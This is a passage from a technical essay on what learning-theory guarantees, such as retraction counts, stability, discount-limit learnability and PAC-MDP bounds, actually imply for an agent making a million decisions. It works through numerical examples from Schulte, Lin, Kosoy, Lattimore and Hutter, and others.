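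So any rule that ever departs from the straight rule is slower on some sequence. But the argument relies only on estimates that rise with every head and fall with every tail. The estimates of the player with 9 million imaginary heads do this too, so that player is speed-optimal in the same sense, and speed gives no reason to prefer Reichenbach's rule.

Schulte's second example is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". An emerald is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and examined later. If t is still to come, a hundred green emeralds fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Schulte lets t be any whole number, so infinitely many grue hypotheses compete with "all emeralds are green".

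Suppose an inquirer sees one green emerald and concludes that emeralds will be blue from the third onwards. If the third is green, the inquirer must retract this hypothesis, and if green emeralds keep coming, must eventually settle on "all green". A blue one may then appear and force a second retraction. Someone who says "all green" until a blue emerald appears retracts at most once. Schulte, who credits Kelly with first noticing this, proved that this natural rule is the only reliable, data-minimal one with the fewest retractions in the worst case. The result does not depend on vocabulary, because defining "green" in terms of "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" does not change which observations contradict which hypotheses.

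The approach also extends beyond toy examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a method for inferring conservation laws in particle physics, which adopts laws that allow every reaction observed so far and exclude as many others as possible. It is the only method that minimises retractions here, and with n known particles it retracts at most n times. Given the present evidence, its laws make the same predictions as the conservation of charge, baryon number and three other quantities in the Standard Model.

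### How late and how often

These results show that Carnap's objection does not hold against every long-run standard. But they restrict only which answers an inquirer may give, not how long it may take for the answer to be true or how many times it may be false before then.

Schulte proved that both gaps are unavoidable. A reliable method can have a fixed deadline only if the evidence is certain to settle the question by some known time, and a bounded number of errors only if the evidence is certain to settle it eventually. Neither condition holds for the ravens, because no number of black ravens proves that all are black. Any reliable inquirer has to start answering "yes" after some run of black ravens, but the first white one may still be arbitrarily far off, and every "yes" before it arrives is an error.

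Counting retractions can therefore hide many wrong answers. If the first white raven is number 900,000, the model inquirer gives a wrong answer 899,999 times but retracts only once, and so does as well as possible by Schulte's standard. The inquirer also gets no signal when it converges to "yes". Schulte quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer.

### Changing the possibilities or the aims

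The recommendations also depend on what the inquirer takes to be possible. *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (Schulte 2001) gives several versions of the riddle about emeralds. In one, the inquirer knows the last time m at which the colour can change, so the evidence is certain to settle the question by m. Avoiding retractions then conflicts with speed. An inquirer who puts retractions first should have no opinion beyond the evidence until the question is settled, which may take until m. An inquirer who puts speed first may project "all green" or "all grue" with the change at m.

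This version is the closest to the test case, because no colour change after the millionth decision can matter to the owner. Choosing either of those two fast rules is harmless, since they disagree only about the final emerald. But an inquirer who puts minimising retractions first may hold no opinion for the whole run, which would be useless to someone who has to act.

A version called "Hypergrue", which Schulte attributes to Kelly, allows more possibilities, since a first colour change at step t can be followed by up to t more. Reliable methods still exist, but none has a bounded number of retractions, so minimising the worst-case number of retractions gives no guidance.

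The choice of aims matters just as much. Lin's stability penalises only the withdrawal of a true answer, while Schulte penalises every retraction. Lin argues that his standard is better because giving up a false belief is good, which seems right. But Lin's standard also forbids less, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in discussing work by Konstantin Genin and Kelly. An inquirer can predict after every green emerald that the next will be blue, and be wrong a million times in a row, without ever withdrawing a true hypothesis, because each failed prediction only replaces one false grue hypothesis with another. The inquirer must eventually settle on "all green", but the standard sets no deadline.

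The same move works against Lin's result about ravens, which holds because the question has only two answers, "yes" and "no". Suppose the inquirer asks instead which raven, if any, will be the first nonblack one. The answer "the next one" is then a new hypothesis each time, so the inquirer may give it a million times without violating stability. A standard that rules out counterinduction for one question may therefore permit it for a more detailed question about the same birds.

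Lin also tests the approach on a harder raven problem, where he drops the assumption that a nonblack raven would turn up eventually. There may now be a white raven that the inquirer never meets. A world like this produces exactly the same observations as one where all ravens are black, so any method that reaches the truth in one fails in the other, and even pointwise convergence is impossible.

Following his own advice to look for the best achievable standard, Lin compares nine combinations of where a method converges and how. The highest one that any method can meet has three parts:

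- The method converges in "almost all" worlds. A set of worlds counts as negligible if, whatever the inquirer has seen so far, some further observations would rule out every world in the set.
- No other method converges in all the same worlds and more.
- The method is stable.

Every method that meets this standard avoids counterinduction and eventually answers "yes" if no nonblack raven appears. Such a method fails in exactly those worlds where a nonblack raven exists but never appears.

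This is an impressive result, but it relies on a judgement about which failures to accept. Lin points out that any single world is negligible by this definition, so being negligible doesn't make a world safe to ignore. His argument instead assumes that these standards are worth meeting and that he has ranked them correctly. He adds that his account gives no verdict on still harder problems, where even convergence in almost all worlds is impossible. The best method in Lin's sense is permanently wrong in exactly the case where a system has a fault that normal operation never reveals.

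Statistical questions need still weaker standards. No record of coin flips strictly rules out any chance of heads between 0 and 1, so Lin requires only a high probability of getting close to the truth. Genin's counterpart to stability limits how far the chance of a correct answer may fall as the sample grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a vaccine trial that has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect with 1,000 patients, but only an 80% chance with 1,500. Such reversals can occur with commonly used tests.

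### When the learner pays for its mistakes

In these problems, an inquirer forms opinions about evidence that arrives regardless of those opinions, and a wrong opinion has no consequences beyond being wrong. Schulte and Lin don't claim that their reasoning extends to a learner that acts on its opinions, and much of it does not.

A delivery robot can take a short route over a bridge, earning 1 per trip, or a longer route that earns 0.9. The bridge has held so far, but if it ever fails, the owner loses 200,000 and the short route closes. Until the bridge fails, Lin's and Schulte's reasoning supports the opinion that it will always hold. But over a million trips, crossing earns at most 100,000 more than the longer route, half the cost of a failure. Whether the robot should cross depends on how likely a failure is. Neither stability nor a count of retractions accounts for probabilities or costs,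 so the robot can hold the recommended opinion and still sensibly take the longer route.

The robot's choice also affects what it can learn. Lin's easier problem assumes that a counterexample would eventually appear. A robot that stops using the bridge will never see it fail, so it can't tell a weak bridge from a sound one and faces Lin's harder problem instead.

Stability doesn't carry over directly to actions. For the two slot machines, it would mean that a player never leaves the better machine after starting to play it. If the player starts with machine A, then whatever A has paid so far, it may still be the better machine, because any finite record of wins and losses is possible at any win rate between 0 and 1. The player can therefore never leave A, and if B is better, loses the gap on every play. So a player who never abandons the right choice cannot eventually make the right choice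 in every world. A good player has to go back to the worse machine now and then, which is also why regret in this problem must keep growing.

Putnam's more general idea of asking for the best guarantee available does carry over, but the guarantee must be quantitative. With two machines, UCB1 converges uniformly, and so does a player who wastes a billion plays before starting UCB1. That player may need about 100 billion plays to bring average regret below 1%. To prefer UCB1 without the delay, the owner needs Schulte's standard of the earliest worst-case deadline, or simply a finite-time bound. A finite-time bound applies at every step count, so it limits losses early in the run as well as late.

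Where no uniform guarantee exists, the philosophers' approach can still exclude some bad learners. For the safe whose code may have any number of digits, if a learner tries a wrong code twice, one that tries codes in the same order but skips the repeat dominates it. But no learner that tries each possible code exactly once dominates another such learner, since reaching one code sooner means reaching a different one later. The owner therefore has a reason to choose a learner that does not repeat codes, but no reason of this kind to prefer one order of codes to another.

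## Reading a theorem in which the discount factor approaches one

Some theorems about general agents take a limit in the discount factor γ instead of in time. They compare agents with larger and larger values of γ and show that regret vanishes as γ approaches one. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda relies heavily on results of this form, and the conclusion often appears only as the word "learnable". An owner whose one agent will make a million decisions has to work out what "learnable" implies about regret over that many steps.

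### What "learnable" means

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. Theorists multiply the total by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1 for every γ. Normalised regret is expected regret on this scale, counted from the first step. At an effective horizon of one million, a normalised regret of 0.01 is a loss of 10,000 units of discounted reward.

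*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives the definition, with losses in place of rewards. A class of environments is learnable if "there exists a family of policies", one policy π_γ for each γ, such that in every environment of the class

Normalised regret of π_γ → 0 as γ → 1

The full term there is "non-anytime learnable", because each γ may have its own policy. An anytime algorithm such as UCB1 doesn't need to know in advance how long it will run.

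A single family of policies has to work for every environment in the class, but regret may shrink at a different speed in each one as the discount factor approaches one. The guarantee is therefore only pointwise, unless the class is finite, in which case it is uniform.

Many natural classes are learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives as examples all classes of bandits and all classes of finite-state worlds where the agent can get from any state to any other, even if it has only partial information about its current state. Classes with traps are often not learnable, because the regret from an irreversible mistake does not shrink as γ approaches one.

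### Why the agents become more patient

Learning takes time, and the agent loses reward while it learns. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 steps of exploration, earning nothing, before it can act optimally. How much this matters depends on the share of the total discount weight that falls on those steps:

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of the first 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.996% |
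| 0.999 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Running the agent for longer does not help if γ stays fixed, because the first 1,000 steps keep the same share of the weight. Lattimore and Hutter's standards avoid this problem by ignoring past losses. Letting γ approach one still counts early losses but makes them small by giving the future more weight.

Letting γ approach one also changes the conclusion about the Bayes-optimal agent, which is not always asymptotically optimal at a fixed γ. For example, a Bayes-optimal player may permanently abandon the better of two slot machines after a few unlucky plays, because another test costs more than the player expects to gain from it. A more patient player gains more from each test and is less likely to make this mistake. In general, if a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies also learn it,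 provided the prior gives every environment positive probability.

That result still allows large losses in unlikely environments. If regret averaged over the prior is 0.001, the bound on regret in an environment with prior probability 1/10,000 is 10, which is vacuous if regret can't exceed 1.

### One agent from the family

A deployer has one agent with one γ, and learnability doesn't bound the regret of any single policy in the family. Someone could replace the policy for every γ up to 0.999999 with one that always takes the worst action, and the family would still learn the class. A family in which every policy wastes its first billion steps and then behaves well would also learn the class, because the weight of those steps goes to zero as γ approaches one, even though they carry practically all the weight at γ = 0.999999.

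In the limit, any fixed delay also becomes short relative to the effective horizon. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of a hot stove that burns the agent for a certain number of touches and then turns things to gold. If that number grows in proportion to the effective horizon, say to half of it, the agent can test this hypothesis only by being burned for half the horizon. Hypotheses may not depend on γ because allowing this would break learnability.

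The rule permits the hypothesis that a stove turns to gold after exactly 500,000 touches, because a patient enough agent can test it using only a small fraction of its total discount weight. But for an agent with γ = 0.999999, the test would take up 39% of that weight. So the class can be learnable while the deployed agent still faces the dilemma that the rule was meant to exclude.

The owner also has to choose a γ to represent a run of a million decisions. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) shows that maximising discounted reward is equivalent to maximising undiscounted reward over a run of random length. Each step's weight is the probability that the run lasts that long. With γ = 0.999999, the run has a one-in-a-million chance of ending after each decision. Such runs last a million decisions on average, but about 10% end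 within 100,000 and 5% last longer than three million, whereas the owner's run always has exactly a million.

In bandits, a bound on discounted regret easily gives a bound on undiscounted regret, because no play has a higher expected reward than the best machine. Each of the first million steps has a weight of at least 0.37, so undiscounted regret over the run is at most 2.72 times the discounted regret. In other MDPs, this conversion may fail because an agent can temporarily earn more than the best policy, for instance by neglecting maintenance.

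### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Some of these difficulties arise because the agent doesn't know its environment. In a known, finite MDP there is always a single policy, called Blackwell optimal, that is optimal for every γ above some threshold.

Suppose an agent must choose between a job that gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever and a course that gives no reward for 1,000 steps and 1 per step afterwards. The course is better if γ^1000 is greater than 0.6, which requires an effective horizon of at least about 1,960 steps. The Blackwell-optimal policy takes the course. An agent with a horizon of 100 should take the job, so a theorem about the limit uses the wrong benchmark for that agent. The threshold depends on the environment, so an owner who doesn't know the length of the course can't calculate it.

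An older criterion, the long-run average reward per step, is even more lenient, because no finite loss affects the average. A policy that wastes a billion steps before taking the course is average-optimal but not Blackwell optimal, because the wasted steps lower its discounted return at every γ.

Other standards, ordered by strictness, lie between these two. The weakest requires that actions give up no long-run average reward. The next also requires that any loss in total reward shrink to zero as γ approaches one.

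### A rate with an unstated constant

One theorem in Kosoy's programme uses the first two rungs of this ladder. The class contains N worlds with the same reward function, each of them a finite MDP, and the agent may hand any decision to a mentor (Kosoy's word is "advisor"). The mentor has to be "sane" in the true world. It never takes an action from below the bottom rung, and it always has a probability greater than some fixed ε of choosing an action on the second. Under these assumptions, for some constant C,

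Normalised regret ≤ C × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

At an effective horizon of one million, (1 − γ)^(1/4) is about 0.032. The loss is therefore at most about 32,000C units of discounted reward, but the theorem doesn't give a value for C. If C is 32 or more, the bound is vacuous.

The proof shows some of what goes into the constant. The agent samples a possible world from its beliefs, follows a good policy for that world for a while, and then samples again. It permanently discards any world whose probability falls below a cutoff. Both the time between samples and the cutoff depend on γ, so someone has to tune the agent in advance. At a horizon of one million, the agent samples every 31 steps and the cutoff is 3.2%. At a horizon of 10,000, the figures are 10 steps and 10%.

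The proof requires the cutoff to be lower than 1/N, so with these settings it covers at most 31 worlds at a horizon of one million. Covering 1,000 worlds would take a horizon of more than a trillion steps. The bound for any one world also includes a term of 2N(N − 1) times the cutoff, to allow for the agent discarding the true world by mistake. With five worlds and a horizon of one million, this term alone exceeds 1. Other settings might give a better bound at this horizon, but someone would have to work them out.

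For a countably infinite class, the result is learnability with no rate at all. It follows from a general fact that *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also uses, that a countable class is learnable if every finite part of it is. One way to prove this is to patch policies together:

1. List the worlds in some order. For each n, the first n worlds form a finite class, so some family of policies learns them.
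2. Find a value γ_n above which that family has regret below 1/n in all n worlds. Choose these values so that they increase towards one.
3. For any γ between γ_n and γ_(n+1), use the policy that handles the first n worlds.

As γ approaches one, every world is eventually on the agent's list, so regret goes to zero in each. But the policy for a particular γ may ignore every world after the nth. If the owner's world is number n + 1, the theorem doesn't limit the deployed agent's regret.

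### Faster rates in worlds without traps

Kosoy also derived bounds for agents that have no mentor and never get a reset, on the assumption that the worlds contain no traps. They shrink faster as γ rises:

| Worlds | Order of normalised regret | At a horizon of one million |
|---|---|---|
| Finite class, traps allowed, sane mentor | (1 − γ)^(1/4) | 0.032 |
| Deterministic, no traps, no resets | (1 − γ)^(1/3) | 0.010 |
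| Random, no traps, no resets | √((1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))) | 0.0037 |
| Deterministic, with regular resets | (1 − γ)^(1/2) | 0.001 |

Each figure omits a constant factor, and these factors differ, so the table does not show which bound is smallest at this horizon. The last three rows bound regret averaged over a prior, so they have the weakness for unlikely worlds described above.

The results for deterministic worlds use the entropy of the prior, which is low when the prior concentrates on a few worlds, and the prediction dimension, which is roughly the number of surprises the agent can meet before its hypotheses determine everything else. The prediction dimension can be much smaller than the number of states. For example, a ring of 100 cells, each on or off, has about 10^30 states. If a cell's next state depends on itself, its two neighbours and the agent's choice between two actions, the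 prediction dimension is at most 24, because the agent only has to learn one local rule. This is an advantage over most textbook bounds, which grow with the number of states.

The bound for random worlds replaces the number of states and actions with three measures of the class's complexity. It also includes the most reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state rather than a good one. If that loss is 10 units and the class has five hypotheses, the factor multiplying 0.0037 could easily be about 60. The bound on expected regret is then over 20% of the maximum, before including the theorem's unstated constant.

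Its no-trap condition is also stricter. Every state must offer the same long-run average reward, so that not even bad luck can permanently lower that average. Kosoy noted that the proof would yield a concrete, though convoluted, bound at a fixed γ, but the theorem itself covers only the limit as γ approaches one.

### Keeping γ fixed

Another approach keeps γ fixed and counts steps. Average-reward theory compares a learner's reward with the best long-run average, which can be unfair over a short run. Suppose a factory takes ten million steps to build and then yields 1 per step, while a simpler job yields 0.5 per step from the start. After a million steps, an agent that took the job appears to have lost 500,000, although no agent could have earned more in that time.

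In 2020, researchers proposed a family of measures called γ-regret for time budgets that are small relative to the complexity of the environment. These measures replace the long-run average with a discounted benchmark, so the learner is judged against what it could achieve within about one effective horizon. With S states, A actions and T steps, the best possible worst-case γ-regret is of order

√(S × A × T / (1 − γ))

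apart from logarithmic factors. Take 10 states, 5 actions and a million steps, and set the remaining factors to 1. With an effective horizon of 100, γ-regret is about 71,000, or 7% of the maximum. With a horizon of 10,000, it is about 707,000, and from 20,000 upwards the bound is vacuous. An upper and a lower bound agree on this order, so a better algorithm couldn't change the picture much without further assumptions about the world. The owner can have a meaningful guarantee against a short-sighted benchmark or a vacuous one against a far-sighted benchmark.

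Mandal and colleagues also keep γ fixed, but their agent gets many runs and returns to a starting state after each. Their algorithm is given the discount weights and uses them to decide how far ahead to plan. Total regret over K runs is at most of order √(S × A × K)/(1 − γ)^1.5. At γ = 0.999999, with the same 10 states and 5 actions, this bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 50 million runs. When the distribution of run lengths is unknown, their method estimates it from run to run, which doesn't help an owner with a single run.

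### Beliefs that are sets of distributions

All these bounds assume that the real environment belongs to the class, and a policy that learns the class can fail badly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two actions, one of which is always worse. The policy takes the worse action as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the better action the first time the pattern breaks. In any bandit, observations alternate perfectly only by chance, for about two steps on average, so the policy has almost no regret. But if the environment really does alternate for a million steps, the policy takes the worse action at every one of them.

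Infra-Bayesianism, the framework behind Kosoy's models that use convex sets of distributions, makes it easier for a hypothesis to be true. For example, a hypothesis can specify that the stove burns and leave the weather open. The agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set, and its regret is the gap between its worst-case result and the best achievable worst-case result. Learnability is defined as before, with these looser hypotheses in place of environments, and everything above about families and limits still applies.

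Using sets does not automatically remove the failure. Suppose that observing a 1 reduces reward more than choosing the wrong action does. A hostile world that can produce the alternating pattern would do more damage by showing 1 every time, so the foolish policy still has low regret under every hypothesis that treats each step separately. A richer class that includes a hypothesis fitting the pattern does rule the policy out. The post calls the general guarantees available so far "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones.

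*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a finite-time bound for this framework. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action, receives an observation and calculates a reward between 0 and 1 by a known rule. The environment may pick a different distribution from the allowed set each round, in response to everything the agent has done. The class must contain at least one model whose limits the environment always stays within. The benchmark is T times the reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew that model.

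This benchmark can be much lower than the one used for ordinary regret. If the true model guarantees that a machine pays at least 0.7 per round, and it actually pays 0.8, an agent that earns 0.7 from another machine has no regret in this sense. Yet it earns 100,000 less over a million rounds than the best policy for the actual environment. Appel and Kosoy chose the lower benchmark because, for some robust MDPs, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

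For any chosen failure probability δ, their theorem states that

Regret(T) ≤ 2T × D + α + 2Tδ

D, a version of the "decision-estimation coefficient", measures how much reward per round the agent may have to give up because it cannot yet tell the models apart. It depends on the class and on a precision √(β/T), where β limits the total error of the agent's estimates. The term α limits how much the agent overestimates its rewards in total. Overestimation needs a separate limit because an estimate of 0.9 is consistent with a model that guarantees at least 0.7, even if the machine pays 0.8.

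Appel and Kosoy construct an estimator that works like a prediction market, with a bettor for each model in a finite class. For m models, apart from a negligible correction,

- β ≤ ln(2m/δ)
- α ≤ √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

With a million rounds, 1,000 models and δ = 1/10,000, the last two terms of the regret bound add up to about 6,160. The precision is 0.0041. If D were also 0.0041, the first term would be 8,200 and the whole bound about 14,400, or 1.4% of the maximum reward. The formula has no unstated constant, but someone still has to bound D for the class. If D is 0.5 or more, the regret bound is vacuous.

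Appel and Kosoy define "learnable" differently. They call a class learnable if some algorithm, which may be tuned to T, has worst-case regret of order T^p over the whole class for some p below 1. This guarantee is uniform and includes a rate, but its constant factor may still be unknown.

Their framework covers robust MDPs if each round is a whole episode and each action is a complete policy for it. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, regret over T episodes is at most of order √(H² × S³ × A × T), again ignoring logarithmic factors. They assume that, in at least one permitted version of the world, no policy can expect more than 1 in total reward per episode. With 100-step episodes, 10 states and 5 actions, a million decisions make 10,000 episodes. Regret then cannot exceed 10,000, but the formula gives about 707,000. The formula gives less than the maximum possible regret only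 after 50 million episodes, or five billion decisions. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether a polynomial-time one can achieve regret of order √T.

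## Putting numbers into a sample-complexity bound

A finite-time bound can count mistakes instead of lost reward. A step is bad if, from the current state, the agent's policy is worth less than the best policy by more than a chosen margin ε. An algorithm's sample complexity is its number of bad steps. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, the effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε and 1/δ. The bound covers every finite MDP of the given size, so unlike UCB1's logarithmic bound, it doesn't depend on an unknown gap.

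Suppose the agent in the test case faces 100 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1. The largest possible value is then 100. The owner will accept a policy whose value is up to a tenth of that below optimal (ε = 10) and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails.

### How R-MAX learns

*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) gives a compact proof for R-MAX, a well-known PAC-MDP algorithm. R-MAX counts how often the agent has tried each state-action pair. A pair is "unknown" until the agent has tried it m times, and R-MAX gives every unknown pair the highest value that any pair could have (100 in the example). After m tries the pair is "known", and R-MAX calculates its value from the rewards and next states recorded on those tries. The agent always takes the action with the highest value, so it tends to choose unknown actions until they become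 known.

The proof limits how often this can go wrong:

1. Imagine a world that matches the real one for known pairs but pays the maximum forever once the agent tries an unknown pair. If m is large enough, the agent's estimates are accurate for this imaginary world.
2. The imaginary world is at least as good as the real one, so the agent never badly underestimates what it could achieve.
3. The agent's real result can therefore fall well short of the best only if it has a fair chance of meeting an unknown pair within about one horizon. This chance is at least ε divided by twice the largest value, or 5% in the example.
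4. Each of the S × A pairs stays unknown for at most m tries, so the agent can meet unknown pairs at most S × A × m times. With high probability, it uses up these meetings within a limited number of bad steps.

The final bound is of order S²AH⁶/ε³. In the example, its factors are:

- Small errors in the estimated next-state probabilities add up over the horizon, and each can cost up to the largest value. To get values right to within 10, the agent needs these probabilities to within about ε/H² = 0.001. Sampling error shrinks like √(S/m), so m has to be about SH⁴/ε², or 100 million.
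- With 400 pairs, the agent can meet unknown pairs 40 billion times.
- Each meeting may take about H/ε = 10 horizons to happen.
- Each horizon is 100 steps long.

The product is 4 × 10^13 bad steps, or 40 million years at a million decisions a year. The logarithmic factors multiply both figures by about 7.5, and the constant in front is unstated.

### The table of exponents

Later algorithms and proofs have reduced these powers. MBIE (model-based interval estimation) uses confidence intervals instead of a cut-off at m tries, and has the same bound as R-MAX. Delayed Q-learning stores one value per pair instead of a full model, which removes a factor of S from the bound but adds powers of H and 1/ε. Its bound is therefore smaller in the example only if there are more than 1,000 states. MoRMax, by Szita and Szepesvári, removes the same factor without adding any powers.

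*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) analyses a variant of the UCRL algorithm and reduces the bound's dependence on the horizon to the third power. *UBEV* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) studies an agent that acts in episodes of H steps and lets the environment's rules differ from step to step within an episode, which makes the problem harder.

| Algorithm | Bound without constants and logarithms | In the example |
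|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | SAH⁸/ε⁴ steps | 4 × 10^14 |
| R-MAX and MBIE | S²AH⁶/ε³ steps | 4 × 10^13 |
| MoRMax | SAH⁶/ε² steps | 4 × 10^12 |
| UBEV | S²AH⁴/ε² episodes | 4 × 10^10 (4 × 10^12 steps) |
| UCRL variant, any MDP | S²AH³/ε² steps | 4 × 10^8 |
| UCRL variant, at most two next states per pair | SAH³/ε² steps | 4 × 10^6 |

Published tables need careful reading because their conventions differ. Dann and colleagues list MBIE's bound as S²AH⁶/ε², which comes to 4 × 10^14 here. Their table counts episodes, so this equals 4 × 10^16 steps, and the listed bound has one fewer power of 1/ε than the original. They also list their own algorithm's bound with S instead of S², which their theorem justifies only for ε below 1/(S²A), or 0.000025 in the example.

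The scale of ε matters even more. Some papers scale values to lie between 0 and 1, so the example's margin becomes 0.1 and the R-MAX expression becomes S²AH³/ε³. This has H³ instead of H⁶ but gives the same number of steps. Putting 0.1 into the unscaled expression by mistake gives 4 × 10^19 steps, a million times too many.

### Where the last powers of the horizon come from

Lattimore and Hutter explain their improvement with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives 0. The agent stays in the rewarding state with probability p at each step. An error in its estimate of p changes the estimated value by about H² times that error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives the same margin of error for every probability, and with it the agent needs about H⁴/ε² visits, or a million in the example.

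But p matters this much only when it is very close to 1, and such probabilities are easier to estimate because the outcome rarely varies. Bernstein's inequality accounts for this low variance and reduces the requirement to H³/ε², or 10,000 visits.

Their proof assumes that each state-action pair has at most two possible next states and that the algorithm knows which two. Without that assumption the bound gains a factor of S. Its logarithmic factors are also much larger than those for R-MAX. The figure of 4 million steps leaves them out, as is usual. With the example's numbers they multiply to about 27,000, which raises the bound to roughly 10^11 steps, still without its constant.

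### What no algorithm can beat

Lattimore and Hutter also proved a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is an MDP in which, with probability at least δ, the number of bad steps is at least

c₁ × (SAH³/ε²) × ln(c₂/δ)

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants that the paper leaves unspecified. Apart from constants and logarithms, this matches their upper bound, so better proofs cannot reduce the exponents much further for MDPs with two next states.

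In the example, the middle factor is 4 million, but the theorem doesn't apply there. In the hard MDP, the agent waits for about one horizon and then picks an action. Most actions lead with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 or a state that gives 0, where the agent stays for about another horizon before starting again. One action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + 16ε/H. With ε = 10, this would be 2.1, which exceeds 1, so the construction works only when ε is at most 1/32 of the largest value.

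At a margin of 1% (ε = 1), the middle factor is 400 million. The better action leads to the good state 66% of the time, and the agent needs to try an action roughly 40 times to detect such a difference. If it has to do this for 400 pairs and wait 100 steps before each try, it needs about 1.6 million steps. The waiting steps count as bad because the agent plans the wrong action throughout. The constants therefore reduce the 400 million to a rough estimate of 1.6 million, which is close to the length of the owner's run.

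The lower bound applies to an environment chosen to be hard for the algorithm, and only to the unluckiest runs in it. An owner's actual environment may be much easier. An earlier lower bound by Strehl and colleagues had no horizon factor, and for the example it gives about 30 bad steps before multiplying by its constant. These lower bounds and the upper bounds don't settle whether a million decisions are enough.

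### The value of m in theory and in practice

If the owner sets m to the 100 million that the theory requires, the agent learns nothing during its million-step run. No pair can become known in that time, so every action keeps the same optimistic value. If the algorithm breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, the agent takes that action in every state all year, whatever rewards it receives. A pair could become known only if the unstated constant in the formula for m is below about 0.01.

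A million decisions spread evenly over 400 pairs give each pair 2,500 tries and leave the agent no time to use what it has learned. Anyone running R-MAX on such a problem would choose a far smaller m, perhaps 50. The agent might do well, but the theorem would no longer cover it. With 50 tries per pair, the proof guarantees only that the absolute errors in a pair's estimated next-state probabilities add up to at most about 1.8, and the largest possible total is 2.

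Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, complained that papers on PAC-MDP algorithms seldom include experiments with the algorithm they analyse, and that the experiments they do include usually use parameters tuned to values for which the guarantee no longer holds. He credits Kolter and Ng, Brunskill and others with noticing this earlier, and cites Li's observation that practitioners still prefer heuristics.

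His own experiment used a chain of five states, where the best policy is to go to the far end but small rewards encourage the agent to stay at the start. With γ = 0.95, the largest possible value is 20. For ε = 2 and a 5% chance of failure, the theoretical m for MBIE is about half a million tries of each state-action pair, leaving out the constant factor. MBIE performed reasonably only with settings for which the guarantee doesn't hold. A guarantee with ε = 20 or more is vacuous here because every policy is within 20 of the best.

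Kawaguchi responded by weakening the benchmark. His algorithm only has to do nearly as well as the best policy it could find with h more observations of each pair, chosen as favourably as possible. It plans as if the next h tries of each action all lead to the best state. It outperformed the other algorithms on the chain.

In the owner's example with h = 1, Kawaguchi's theorem limits deliberate exploration to about 360,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, which fits within the run. But its bound on steps that fall short of the weaker benchmark is about 280 million, more than the whole run. His complaint seems fair, and his algorithm addresses the over-exploration, but the owner still has no usable bound on losses.

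Prior knowledge can also reduce the bound. Strehl and colleagues proved a version of the R-MAX bound for agents that start with upper limits on the value of each state-action pair. If the owner can show that no policy in the example is worth more than 20, and keeps ε at 10, the bound falls by a factor of 125, to about 3 × 10^11. If each pair can lead to only a few next states, the bound falls by a further factor of about S. Strehl and colleagues agree that worst-case bounds can be too conservative for the MDPs found in practice, but argue that the analysis is still useful for designing practical algorithms.

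### What the count leaves out

Suppose a much better theorem guaranteed at most 1,000 bad steps in the owner's run, which is 0.1% of the decisions, or about nine hours of a year's operation. As Strehl and colleagues point out, the definition of PAC-MDP doesn't limit when the bad steps happen or how bad they are. They contrast this with ordinary PAC learning, where the learner makes all its mistakes in a training phase before anyone relies on the result.

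Late mistakes are normal for R-MAX. If the agent first reaches a state at step 900,000, all the actions there are unknown, and it starts testing them then. It may try an action that a person would recognise as destructive, because the algorithm assumes that every untested action is excellent.

The worst mistake can also add little to the count. An agent may make a single bad step on its way into a trap, and all its later steps then count as good, as they do under asymptotic optimality.

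An agent can also lose reward on steps within the margin. If it earns 0.9 per step when it could earn 1, its value falls short by exactly 10, so with ε = 10 none of its steps counts as bad. Over a million decisions, it still loses 100,000 in reward.

### Combining the count with regret

A PAC-MDP guarantee for one margin therefore doesn't limit regret. R-MAX uses only the first m observations of each pair, so an agent may stop improving once it is within ε of optimal and keep losing a little at every step. A regret bound doesn't limit the number of mistakes either. In the earlier bandit example, the player who uses the bad machine at plays 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has very low regret but makes infinitely many bad plays.

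Dann and colleagues proposed uniform-PAC, a guarantee that covers both asymptotic convergence and finite-time performance. For a given ε, an episode is bad if the algorithm's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, a uniform-PAC algorithm keeps the number of bad episodes below a polynomial bound for every ε at the same time. The algorithm cannot depend on a chosen ε, and with the same probability it converges to the best policy.

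A regret bound follows by a short argument. Suppose that, for every ε, at most C/ε² episodes fall short by more than ε. Rank the first K episodes from worst to best. The kth worst can fall short by at most √(C/k), because otherwise there would be too many episodes above that level. Adding up these limits gives

Regret over K episodes ≤ 2√(CK)

UBEV achieves this kind of guarantee by updating its policy after every episode and never discarding data. Its confidence intervals hold for all episodes at once and do not depend on ε. In brief simulations, it outperformed earlier algorithms that have sample-complexity guarantees.

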